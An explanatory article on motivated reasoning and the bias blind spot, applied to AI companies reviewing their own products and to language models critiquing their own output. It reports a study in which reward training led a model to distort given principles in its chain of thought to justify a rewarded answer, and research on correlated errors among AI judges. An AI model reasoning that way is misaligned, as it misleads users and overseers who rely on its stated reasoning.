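# Limits of self-examination for detecting motivated reasoning in AI systems and their developers

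## What motivated reasoning is and how it can be detected

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a conclusion, or stake in it, shapes how they seek, weigh or describe the evidence, usually without their noticing. Psychologists have studied it in smokers reading about the risks of smoking, sports fans explaining a defeat and voters judging policies.

Motivated reasoning also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies test their own products before release and earn money from releasing them. AI systems now check a lot of written work, including their own. In both cases, whoever produced the reasoning also checks it. Whether such a check can work depends on what it has to detect.

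### A wish, within the limits of what one can justify

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of psychological experiments. Kunda defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. The term "motivated reasoning" usually refers to reasoning with a directional goal.

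A directional goal does not let people believe whatever they like. In Kunda's account they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. The bias enters during the search. People recall some of the relevant facts and rules and miss others, and they do not realize that with the opposite wish they might have built an equally respectable case for the opposite conclusion. They therefore feel objective. (They also see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that psychologists call the bias blind spot.)

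In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious, and men showed no such difference. The men are a useful comparison because they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as the women but had nothing to lose if the article was right. In a related study by Sherman and Kunda, readers with a reason to dislike a finding rated the research methods behind it as less sound. They still rated the strong parts of the research above the weak parts, so their reaction would have looked like ordinary careful criticism.

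Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with lying, ordinary error, and other biases. A liar knows that the conclusion is false or unsupported, whereas a motivated reasoner believes it. An analyst who reads every ambiguous test result in a product's favor, and ends up convinced that the product is safe, has not lied to anyone. Ordinary error has no preferred direction, so a mistyped figure is as likely to hurt the product as to help it. Some biases push in one direction but serve no interest, such as anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it.

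Trying harder does not reliably correct any of these. Kunda cited several studies in which incentives or appeals to be accurate left a bias in place, probably because people had no better method to switch to. Kunda also suspected that extra effort might worsen motivated reasoning by helping people build better justifications for what they already wanted to believe, but in 1990 nobody had seriously tested that idea.

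### In what sense a language model has an interest

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text it receives into short pieces called tokens, calculates a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of writing.

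Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces several responses to the same request, each response receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs. Training reinforces whatever scores well, regardless of the reason, so if raters tend to give flattering answers higher marks, flattery becomes more common.

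Many current models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. This text can change the answer because each new token depends on the text so far. It reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, but it may not be accurate.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, showed how scoring can create a lasting tendency. They had a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, write 16 responses to each request, then trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. They went through the whole set of requests ten times. Some requests asked whether to choose a guaranteed, middling outcome or a gamble. One training run rewarded recommending the guaranteed outcome, and another rewarded recommending the gamble. They then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite of what its training had rewarded.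 The further the training had gone, the less the models followed these principles, and the more they distorted them in their chains of thought to fit the rewarded recommendation. This happened whichever recommendation was rewarded, so the subject matter alone cannot explain it.

A model can have an "interest" in the sense that training has given it a tendency towards some outputs, which persists when the evidence or the instructions favor others. The word describes the behavior and its origin, and implies nothing about feelings. Howe and Carroll's experiment is a fairly artificial demonstration because every training example pushed the model the same way, and they doubt that a leading company would train on data made up entirely of such conflicts.

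Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. It can be faithful and still motivated if that process was biased towards a predetermined result. So even a completely faithful record of a model's reasoning would not show that the reasoning was sound.

### Three kinds of self-examination

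Self-examination is any check that the party being checked carries out itself. Introspection means finding out about one's own mental or internal states by looking inward, without observing one's own behavior. An engineer introspects when she asks herself whether the launch date has influenced how she interpreted a test result.

Self-critique is a language model's assessment of its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests one reason it can fail. Most of the models it tested did not correct errors in their own text, but did correct the same kind of error when it came from outside. They were able to correct their own errors, since inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made a correction more likely.

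Internal review is a company's examination of its own product. It looks more independent than introspection or self-critique because the reviewers often didn't build the product. But they share an employer, much of their information and, in many cases, a financial stake with the people who did.

### The counterfactual test

If self-examination is unreliable, the alternative is to observe behavior. Kunda described a general test that compares how people with opposite goals respond to the same message, or how people with the same goal respond to messages with opposite conclusions. In the simplest version, the tester keeps the evidence fixed, changes or removes the reasoner's interest in the outcome, and sees whether the conclusion changes.

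In a hypothetical experiment, 200 reviewers read the same safety report on a new AI system, and 100 of them, chosen at random, will receive a bonus if the system goes on sale. Of the reviewers with a bonus at stake, 72 judge the system safe, compared with 48 of the others. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average in skill, temperament and prior opinion, so the bonus explains the gap of 24 percentage points, give or take about 13 points for chance.

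The group results don't show whether the bonus swayed a particular reviewer who approved the system. Nearly half of the reviewers without a bonus also approved, so she may well have approved without one. If the bonus turned nobody against the system, about 48 of the 72 approvals would have happened anyway and about 24 would not, but there is no way to tell which. Comparing her with one colleague who had no bonus doesn't help much, since two reviewers without a bonus would disagree with each other about half the time. She can also give reasons for her verdict, and they may be good ones. Every reviewer in the group can therefore deny in good faith that the bonus swayed her, even though the group as a whole is clearly biased.

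Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that nobody can establish bias in a single human decision, because nobody can send the person back to decide again without the biasing fact. With a language model, a researcher can delete the fact from the text and run the model again. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a single rerun can give a different answer by chance. Christian and Mazor avoided this problem by reading the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" directly. A company's decision to release a product is closer to the human case, because it happens once and nobody can rerun it with a copy of the company that has nothing to gain.

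A gap between the groups shows that the interest changed the verdict, which may be enough for someone relying on that verdict. It doesn't show which group is right, since the reviewers without a bonus may have been too strict. It also doesn't separate motivated reasoning from lying, since some of the 24 extra approvals may have come from reviewers who didn't believe their own verdicts.

Prior beliefs make motivated reasoning harder to detect, at least when people have not been randomly assigned an interest in the conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people often want their existing beliefs to be true, so a wish and a belief can produce the same pattern of judgments. Employees who own shares in an AI company may rate its product as safer than outsiders do because of the shares, but they may also have joined the company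 because they already thought well of its work. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured beliefs and wishes separately. Participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some of them without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in their judgments.

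Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by changing the order in which people received information. Someone who weighs evidence rationally should reach the same conclusion whatever order it arrives in. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposition. Some learned their side before reading the facts and others afterwards, so everyone ended up with the same kinds of information. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance seems to have affected how people took in the facts.

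In a companion experiment, participants only evaluated the propositions and learned which party tended to support them, and the order made no difference. This result is a reason not to assume that motivated reasoning is always present, even in politics, where most people would expect it.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested how prior beliefs affect AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Yang gave agents identical data under different labels, for instance presenting the same medical records as evidence about alcohol or about a COVID-19 vaccine. The agents' conclusions shifted towards what they had already rated as likely. Yang does not treat this shift alone as motivated reasoning, because a careful analyst may also give weight to prior knowledge. Calling it motivated reasoning requires evidence about the process,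 such as an agent searching longer or switching methods when a result goes against its prior belief.

### Why a reviewer with the same premises adds little

Taking away the bonus would not make self-examination reliable, because even a reviewer with no stake can share the author's assumptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety report contains 100 flaws and a competent outsider catches 80 of them. The author is just as competent, but 60 of the flaws follow from a premise the author still accepts, so the author does not see them as flaws. The author catches 80% of the remaining 40, or 32.

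Rereading the report will never get the author past 40 flaws. Adding a second outsider who works independently and catches 80% of what the first one missed raises the total from 80 to 96. But an outsider with so little access to the system that he catches only 30 flaws does worse than the author. The size of the overlap also matters, since the author would catch 72 flaws if the shared premise lay behind only 10.

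Software engineers faced the question of how large the overlap is in practice long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. This method assumes that versions developed independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, *Probably not*, they found that separately written versions often contain similar errors.

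Language models from different companies also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

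Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on what such overlap costs. They had language models decide which of two responses was better and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the judges always err on the same items. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information is

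*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206, this comes to about 3.5. The figure measures how much separate evidence their votes contain, so it does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. To account for some questions being hard for every model, Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did on the same items. The correlation among leading models on that test hardly changed, and the researchers could not identify its cause.

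Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by combining six leading models with five weaker ones. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies, at 93.3%.

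## Why people do not see their own bias

A reviewer whose bonus depends on her verdict could ask herself whether the bonus swayed her. Doctors who accept gifts from drug companies face a similar question. The psychologist Emily Pronin notes in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2006) that doctors recognize such gifts influence other doctors but think they themselves resist. She and her colleagues named this pattern the bias blind spot and have studied it since the early 2000s.

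### The 2002 studies

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) first surveyed 24 students in a Stanford psychology class. The students read descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "effect" and "tendency". The students then rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

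Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates, and for four of the eight biases it was small enough to be due to chance. The students did not rate themselves any better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). People notice these failings sooner or later, for example when they miss a deadline.

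In the third survey, 76 travelers waiting at San Francisco International Airport compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of the average traveler there that day. Six psychology students had separately judged how aware people become of each bias. The travelers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than others to the biases that people rarely notice, and equally susceptible to the ones people do notice. But the rarely noticed biases were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, and the gap correlated more strongly with embarrassment (0.70) than with awareness (0.42). It is therefore unclear from this survey whether the travelers failed to see these biases in themselves or did not want to have them.

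Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. After reading that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way, the students judged how accurate their own ratings had been. Of the 79, only 24% said they had rated themselves too favorably, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

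Some of the students were presumably right, since about 45 of the 91 would belong in the better half if the group was typical of Stanford. But 60 stood by a better-than-average rating, so at least 15 or so must have been wrong, and they had the same grounds for confidence as the students who were right.

In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. Chance decided which student in each pair received a high score and which a low one, so this was a counterfactual test of the kind described earlier. In 15 pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid than the low scorer did. The experimenter then described this self-serving tendency to both students and asked how much the scores had influenced their own opinion of the test and their partner's. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in those 15 pairs rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 on average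 and the influence on themselves at 3.57. Most of the difference came from high scorers who thought their partner was making excuses. On a second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Looking inward and finding nothing

Pronin's explanation builds on Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review of experiments, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people name a cause that seems plausible. They are right if the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice, and otherwise they are wrong without knowing it.

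Pronin (2009), in a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, describes one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Students watched an interview with a college instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. In one version he was warm and likable, and in the other he was cold. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. The students did not realize that his manner had affected their opinion of his accent, and even claimed that his accent had made them like or dislike him.

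People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along.

These findings alone do not explain the blind spot, because if the reviewer applied the same common-sense theories to herself as to everyone else, she would conclude that a bonus probably sways her too. Pronin adds that people judge themselves and others by different evidence. They judge a colleague by what the colleague did, because they cannot look inside the colleague's head. To judge themselves, they look inward for a motive or feeling, such as a wish to protect their ego. Most biases operate without producing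 one, so people find nothing, or find only their sincere intention to be fair, and take this as proof that they were fair. Pronin calls this excessive trust in one's own inward evidence the introspection illusion.

People mistakenly treat finding no bias in themselves as good evidence that they have none. Suppose half of all reviewers are biased, and looking inward reveals the bias to one in ten biased reviewers and never makes an unbiased reviewer think she is biased. A reviewer who looks inward and finds nothing still has a 47% chance of being biased, only slightly less than the 50% chance before she looked.

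When people do find a feeling, they count it as evidence against themselves. In one experiment that Pronin describes, students at a selective American university read a proposal to mark down applicants from the northeastern United States. The proposal irritated students from that region, and they tended to suspect themselves of bias. But the proposal was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the color had been annoying people. Northeastern students who heard this could blame the paper for their irritation, and they rated themselves as less biased than the other northeasterners did. Their stake in the policy was exactly the same. (The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.)

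Pronin and Kugler ran a more direct experiment in 2007, also described in Pronin's chapter. They told all the test-takers that they had done badly on the social intelligence test. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and then rated how biased that judgment might be. Observers saw each test-taker's score and validity rating, and half also heard a recording of the test-taker thinking aloud.

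Observers saw more bias in test-takers who were harsher about the test, with a correlation of 0.48. The test-takers' ratings of their own bias were at most weakly correlated with their harshness (0.17, which could be chance). Hearing the recordings did not change the observers' ratings, so they were not seeing more bias merely because they lacked access to the test-takers' thoughts. The recordings also gave them little reason to change their ratings, since only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased.

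The observers were not necessarily right, since some test-takers may have criticized the test because it was a poor test. The experiment had no high scorers for comparison, so it could not measure how biased the test-takers were. It does show that test-takers and observers were using different evidence.

### What people can report about their own decisions

Newer research suggests that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too sweeping. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers used statistical models to infer the actual weights from the choices.

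The reported and inferred weights matched well. For the average participant, the correlation was at least 0.80 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high when these participants were excluded. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their behavior.

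But the features in these studies were shown on the screen, and all of them were respectable reasons for choosing a home. The reviewer may never consciously consider her bonus, which would not be a respectable reason for calling a product safe. She may be able to report accurately that she gave more weight to the average error rate than to a few alarming failures, but Morris and colleagues did not test whether someone in her position can tell that the bonus made the average seem more important.

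*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a philosophical critique of Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, in which people explained why they had chosen a pair of stockings. It argues that skeptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This argument may successfully defend introspection as a source of knowledge about the mind, but it does not help much with detecting bias, which requires knowing the causes.

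### Whether ability helps

Greater intelligence does not seem to make people's blind spots smaller. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2012 study by West, Meserve and Stanovich. In that study, people who reported higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, or did better on measures of reflective thinking had larger blind spots. They might have been right to think themselves less biased than others, so West and colleagues also tested them for actual biases, such as anchoring. The size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased that person was.

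In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a 14-item questionnaire to measure the blind spot in individuals. They concluded that the blind spot was distinct from intelligence, general decision-making ability and personality traits related to self-esteem. People with larger blind spots were more likely to ignore advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce another bias.

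Mandel and colleagues replaced self-reported SAT scores with a short ability test. More able participants had slightly larger blind spots in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.20. They were less prone to three of the six biases measured in the second experiment, but this did not account for their larger blind spots. Ability seems to protect people from some biases without making them better at judging how biased they are.

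Greater ability could also make motivated reasoning worse, just as Kunda suspected extra effort could. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of figures that was easy to misread. In one version the figures showed whether a skin cream helped or worsened a rash, and people who were good with numbers interpreted them more accurately. In another version the figures showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. Answers to that version split along political lines, most widely among the people who were best with numbers.

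The result became well known, but when Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for the same pattern in a large, representative American sample in 2023, they found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. It is safer to conclude that ability does not reliably protect against motivated reasoning than to conclude that ability makes it worse.

### Replication and rival explanations

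The 2002 studies were small. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, publicly registered their plans and then repeated two of the studies with students in Hong Kong and much larger online samples of Americans. Across three samples, the gap between ratings of self and others had a Cohen's *d* of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), meaning a difference of one standard deviation. This was similar to the original figure of 0.86. Participants were also as reluctant as those in the original study to admit that they had rated themselves too favorably. In the largest sample, only 109 of 621 did so after reading about the better-than-average effect.

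In the replication, unlike in the original study, participants also claimed to be less prone than others to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (*d* = 0.34). This gap was smaller than the one for biases, as the introspection account predicts. But people usually know when they are procrastinating, so a failure to notice cannot easily explain the gap there, and part of the blind spot is probably ordinary self-flattery.

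Repeating a study with the same questions also repeats any problem with those questions. Mandel and colleagues examined that possibility in two experiments with 1,057 participants. In a typical study, participants first read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. When they then rate the average person, they may be repeating what they just read. The description isn't about them in particular, so they feel freer to rate themselves lower. On this view, much of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask the question.

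If this explanation is right, ratings of other people should vary less than self-ratings, and more of them should be above the midpoint of the scale. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint, while 50% did so for themselves. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. They concluded that this explanation had the most support of the three they tested.

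The evidence for this account is weaker than it sounds. People who sincerely believe that others are more biased will also place others above the midpoint more often, so almost any account of the blind spot would make the same prediction. A better test would vary the wording, for example by leaving out the claim that people in general show the bias, and see whether the gap shrinks. Mandel and colleagues did not run this test.

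The introspection account does not easily explain one result in the 2002 data. The first group of Stanford students also rated one of their parents, and on seven of the eight biases they rated the parent about the same as themselves. (On the eighth, they rated the parent as less biased.) The blind spot disappeared even though the students could not look inside their parents' minds any more than a stranger's. Affection might explain this, as might the fact that people know a lot about their parents that a general statement about bias does not override.

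The introspection account also did poorly in the second experiment. Pronin and Kugler had found that people reported looking inward more when they judged themselves, and thinking more about how people generally behave when they judged others. Mandel and colleagues' participants said they relied more on general behavior in both cases, although the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. How much more they relied on introspection for themselves than for others explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. However, the researchers measured this reliance by asking people how they had reached their judgments, a kind of question that Nisbett and Wilson thought people often answer wrongly. Pronin and Kugler's finding that test-takers ignored their own harshness does not depend on such reports.

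The blind spot is therefore well established, at least as a pattern in how people answer questions about bias, but its cause remains uncertain. The wording of the questions could explain much of the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of an abstract "average respondent". Wording is a less convincing explanation for the 2002 study of paired students, who judged themselves and their partners after reading the same description, but that study was small and only one of its two measures showed a clear gap.

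### Teaching people about unconscious influence

Pronin and Kugler also tried to remove the blind spot. They had some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them, while other students read an unrelated article. In what looked like a separate study, all of them then compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of their classmates. The students who had read about unconscious influence showed no blind spot, while the others showed the usual one.

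Knowing about biases in general does not seem to be enough for people to see their own. The Hong Kong students in Chandrashekar and colleagues' study knew about research on biases in judgment, and they still rated themselves as less biased than their peers. The article may have worked because it explained why introspection that finds no sign of bias means little.

Students who read about the limits of introspection changed their opinion of themselves, but Pronin and Kugler did not measure whether they became less biased. Pronin's 2006 review reports that warning people about a bias had done little to prevent it, and leaves open whether teaching them about introspection would lead them to correct their judgments. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with smaller blind spots benefited more from training, which gives some reason for hope. But a reviewer who accepts that a bonus may have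 swayed her still does not know how far to adjust her verdict. The planning fallacy is a discouraging precedent. People eventually find out that they have underestimated a task, but Pronin and colleagues remark, based on their own experience with late manuscripts, that this does not seem to stop them from doing it again.

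## Which debiasing methods work on people

Researchers can't test whether a debiasing method works on motivated reasoning unless they can produce the bias on purpose and measure it. In the early 1990s, three economists and a law professor designed a bargaining experiment that produces and measures the bias in a single session. Three of the four later used it to test ways of removing the bias.

### The accident claim

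*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) used a case from a real lawsuit in Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Participants worked in pairs, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had the same pages.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the payments. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, so a $40,000 settlement meant handing over $4. The pair had 30 minutes to agree. They made simultaneous bids every five minutes, and each failed round cost both of them $5,000 in legal fees, or 50 cents. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The participants did not know this figure.

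A pair that never settled lost half its money to legal fees. The defendant ended up with $4.44 and the plaintiff with $0.56, compared with the $6.94 and $3.06 they would have had if they had agreed on the judge's figure in the first round.

Before bargaining, each participant predicted the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair. Anyone whose prediction came within $5,000 of the real award earned an extra $1, which gave both sides a reason to predict honestly. In an earlier version of the experiment, published in 1993, the researchers also promised not to show the estimates to the other side, so exaggerating them would not help in bargaining.

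According to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments in law and economics, plaintiffs in the 1993 version still predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did, a difference of almost half the actual award. The two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 apart.

### Learning the role late

Pairs who disagreed more about the award were less likely to settle, but this did not prove that the bias was the cause. Stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. In the 1995 experiment, the researchers therefore varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before they read the file. Others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the file and made their predictions.

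Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them late. Predictions differed between the two sides only when people had known their role while reading, which is unsurprising because the others did not yet have a side when they made their predictions. The difference in settlement rates is more informative, because both groups had the same roles and the same money at stake once they started bargaining.

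Wanting to win therefore seems to have biased people mostly while they were reading. This fits Kunda's account, in which bias enters during the search for reasons. It also fits *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), which found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favored their own side.

However, the late group differed from the early group in two ways. They had read the file without an interest in it, and they had also written down a prediction before they knew which prediction would suit them. Either could have protected them. (Writing down the prediction first is a simple form of precommitment, in which people fix part of a judgment before they know what they would like it to be.)

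The effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. As in 1995, people who knew their role before reading the case settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful because the direction was the same and people's one-sided weighing of the legal arguments explained the whole drop in settlements. That conclusion is fairly generous, given how weak the evidence was for any effect.

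### Appeals to good will

Roles can rarely be assigned late outside a laboratory. A driver who has hit a motorcyclist knows at once which side he is on, and a safety reviewer knows who pays her bonus. Most debiasing methods therefore have to work on people who already know what they stand to gain. The simplest methods involve telling people about the problem and relying on their good will to correct for it.

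*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling participants in the accident case about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. The bias blind spot kept the warning from working, because informed participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

Asking people to be neutral did not work either in a later experiment with law students. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 students at two leading American law schools argued an insider trading case in class. They worked in groups of three, with one representing the government, one the defense and one acting as a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters, they learned their roles and argued the case within about 40 minutes. They then anonymously predicted which side would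 win.

More than half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had represented the defense. The justices were in between. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded a randomly chosen half of the class that they had been advocates and asked for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer" before they made their predictions. The reminder had no detectable effect. With only two classes, Spamann could have missed a small effect, but a reminder that worked well should have visibly reduced a bias this large.

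It is debatable whether the students' bias was motivated. They had no money at stake, and they had finished arguing by the time they made their predictions. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes similar studies, including one in which people expected only to help a judge write up a decision already made. Their own verdicts still leaned towards the role they had been given. Because the bias outlasts the role, Spamann thinks it fits better with coherence-based reasoning, in which people settle on a consistent story and adjust their view of the evidence to match.

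That argument is not conclusive, since a student who read the case hoping to win could keep the resulting opinion after she stopped hoping to win. Both explanations suggest that removing an interest may not correct a view someone has already formed. For example, a reviewer who gives up her bonus after reading the safety report may still interpret the report as she did before giving it up.

Professional experience does not reliably remove self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts have it too. They doubt that people would learn from experience, because to learn, a litigant would have to lose repeatedly by more than he expected and then blame his own judgment instead of unfair judges.

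The researchers studied contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, union heads tended to name towns with high teacher salaries as comparable to their own, while board presidents named towns that justified lower offers. A strike was more likely when the two lists had little overlap. Autor points out that this was not an experiment and that the answers may have been strategic, so it is weaker evidence of sincere bias than the accident case.

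### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Other methods give people a procedure to follow. In their 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues used the accident case with 98 business students, whose negotiation results counted towards their course grades. All the students knew their role before reading the file. After reading it, half of them received a short text saying that litigants often fail to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The text asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs. Neither the opponent nor the judge saw the list.

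| | Without the list (26 pairs) | With the list (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of bidding rounds (failure to settle counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is the best evidence that people can reduce their own motivated bias with a procedure they do themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to make a list or not, and their bias came from a real stake in the outcome. The procedure took only a few minutes and changed both their predictions and how they bargained.

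Babcock and colleagues concluded that people who had listed their weaknesses showed no self-serving bias. But with 23 pairs and widely scattered predictions, the true remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about $17,000. The researchers also reported only the gap between the two sides. People who listed their weaknesses agreed more with their opponents, but they may not have come closer to the judge's figure.

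Some students may also have adjusted their predictions because of the text they read, and learned nothing from their lists. The text told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher. The earlier warning failed, which makes this explanation less likely, although the two trials used different texts.

Babcock and colleagues think the list worked because people neglect or discount unfavorable evidence unless something makes them concentrate on it. This could also explain why the warning failed. Someone who hears that she may be biased is likely to look inward for signs of bias, and Pronin's research suggests she will find none. Having to list the weaknesses in her case makes her examine the file instead, which contains evidence of them.

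Loewenstein told Scientific American that the researchers had also tried having people write an essay about the other side's point of view, and that it did not work. One possible reason is that people can describe an opponent's arguments without accepting that any of them damages their own case. According to the same article, listing holes in one's own case "helped a bit", which suggests a smaller effect than the 1997 figures do. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, their review of these experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information and conclude that debiasing can reduce the number of failed negotiations.

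A safety reviewer could easily list the weaknesses in her own case for releasing a product, but her situation differs from the students'. They could lose money or marks if bias kept them from settling, whereas she earns her bonus by approving the product. Their lists were private, but hers might go to her manager or later come out in a lawsuit, which would give her a reason to fill it with minor problems. The trial also does not show that people with an interest in a conclusion would make such lists on their own, because the researchers told the students to make them.

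### Considering the opposite

Listing weaknesses is one of a group of methods in which people look for reasons they might be wrong. Babcock and colleagues chose it because such methods had already worked on several other biases. Two of these, overconfidence and hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were), can occur even when people have no stake in the answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own answers. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias by asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently.

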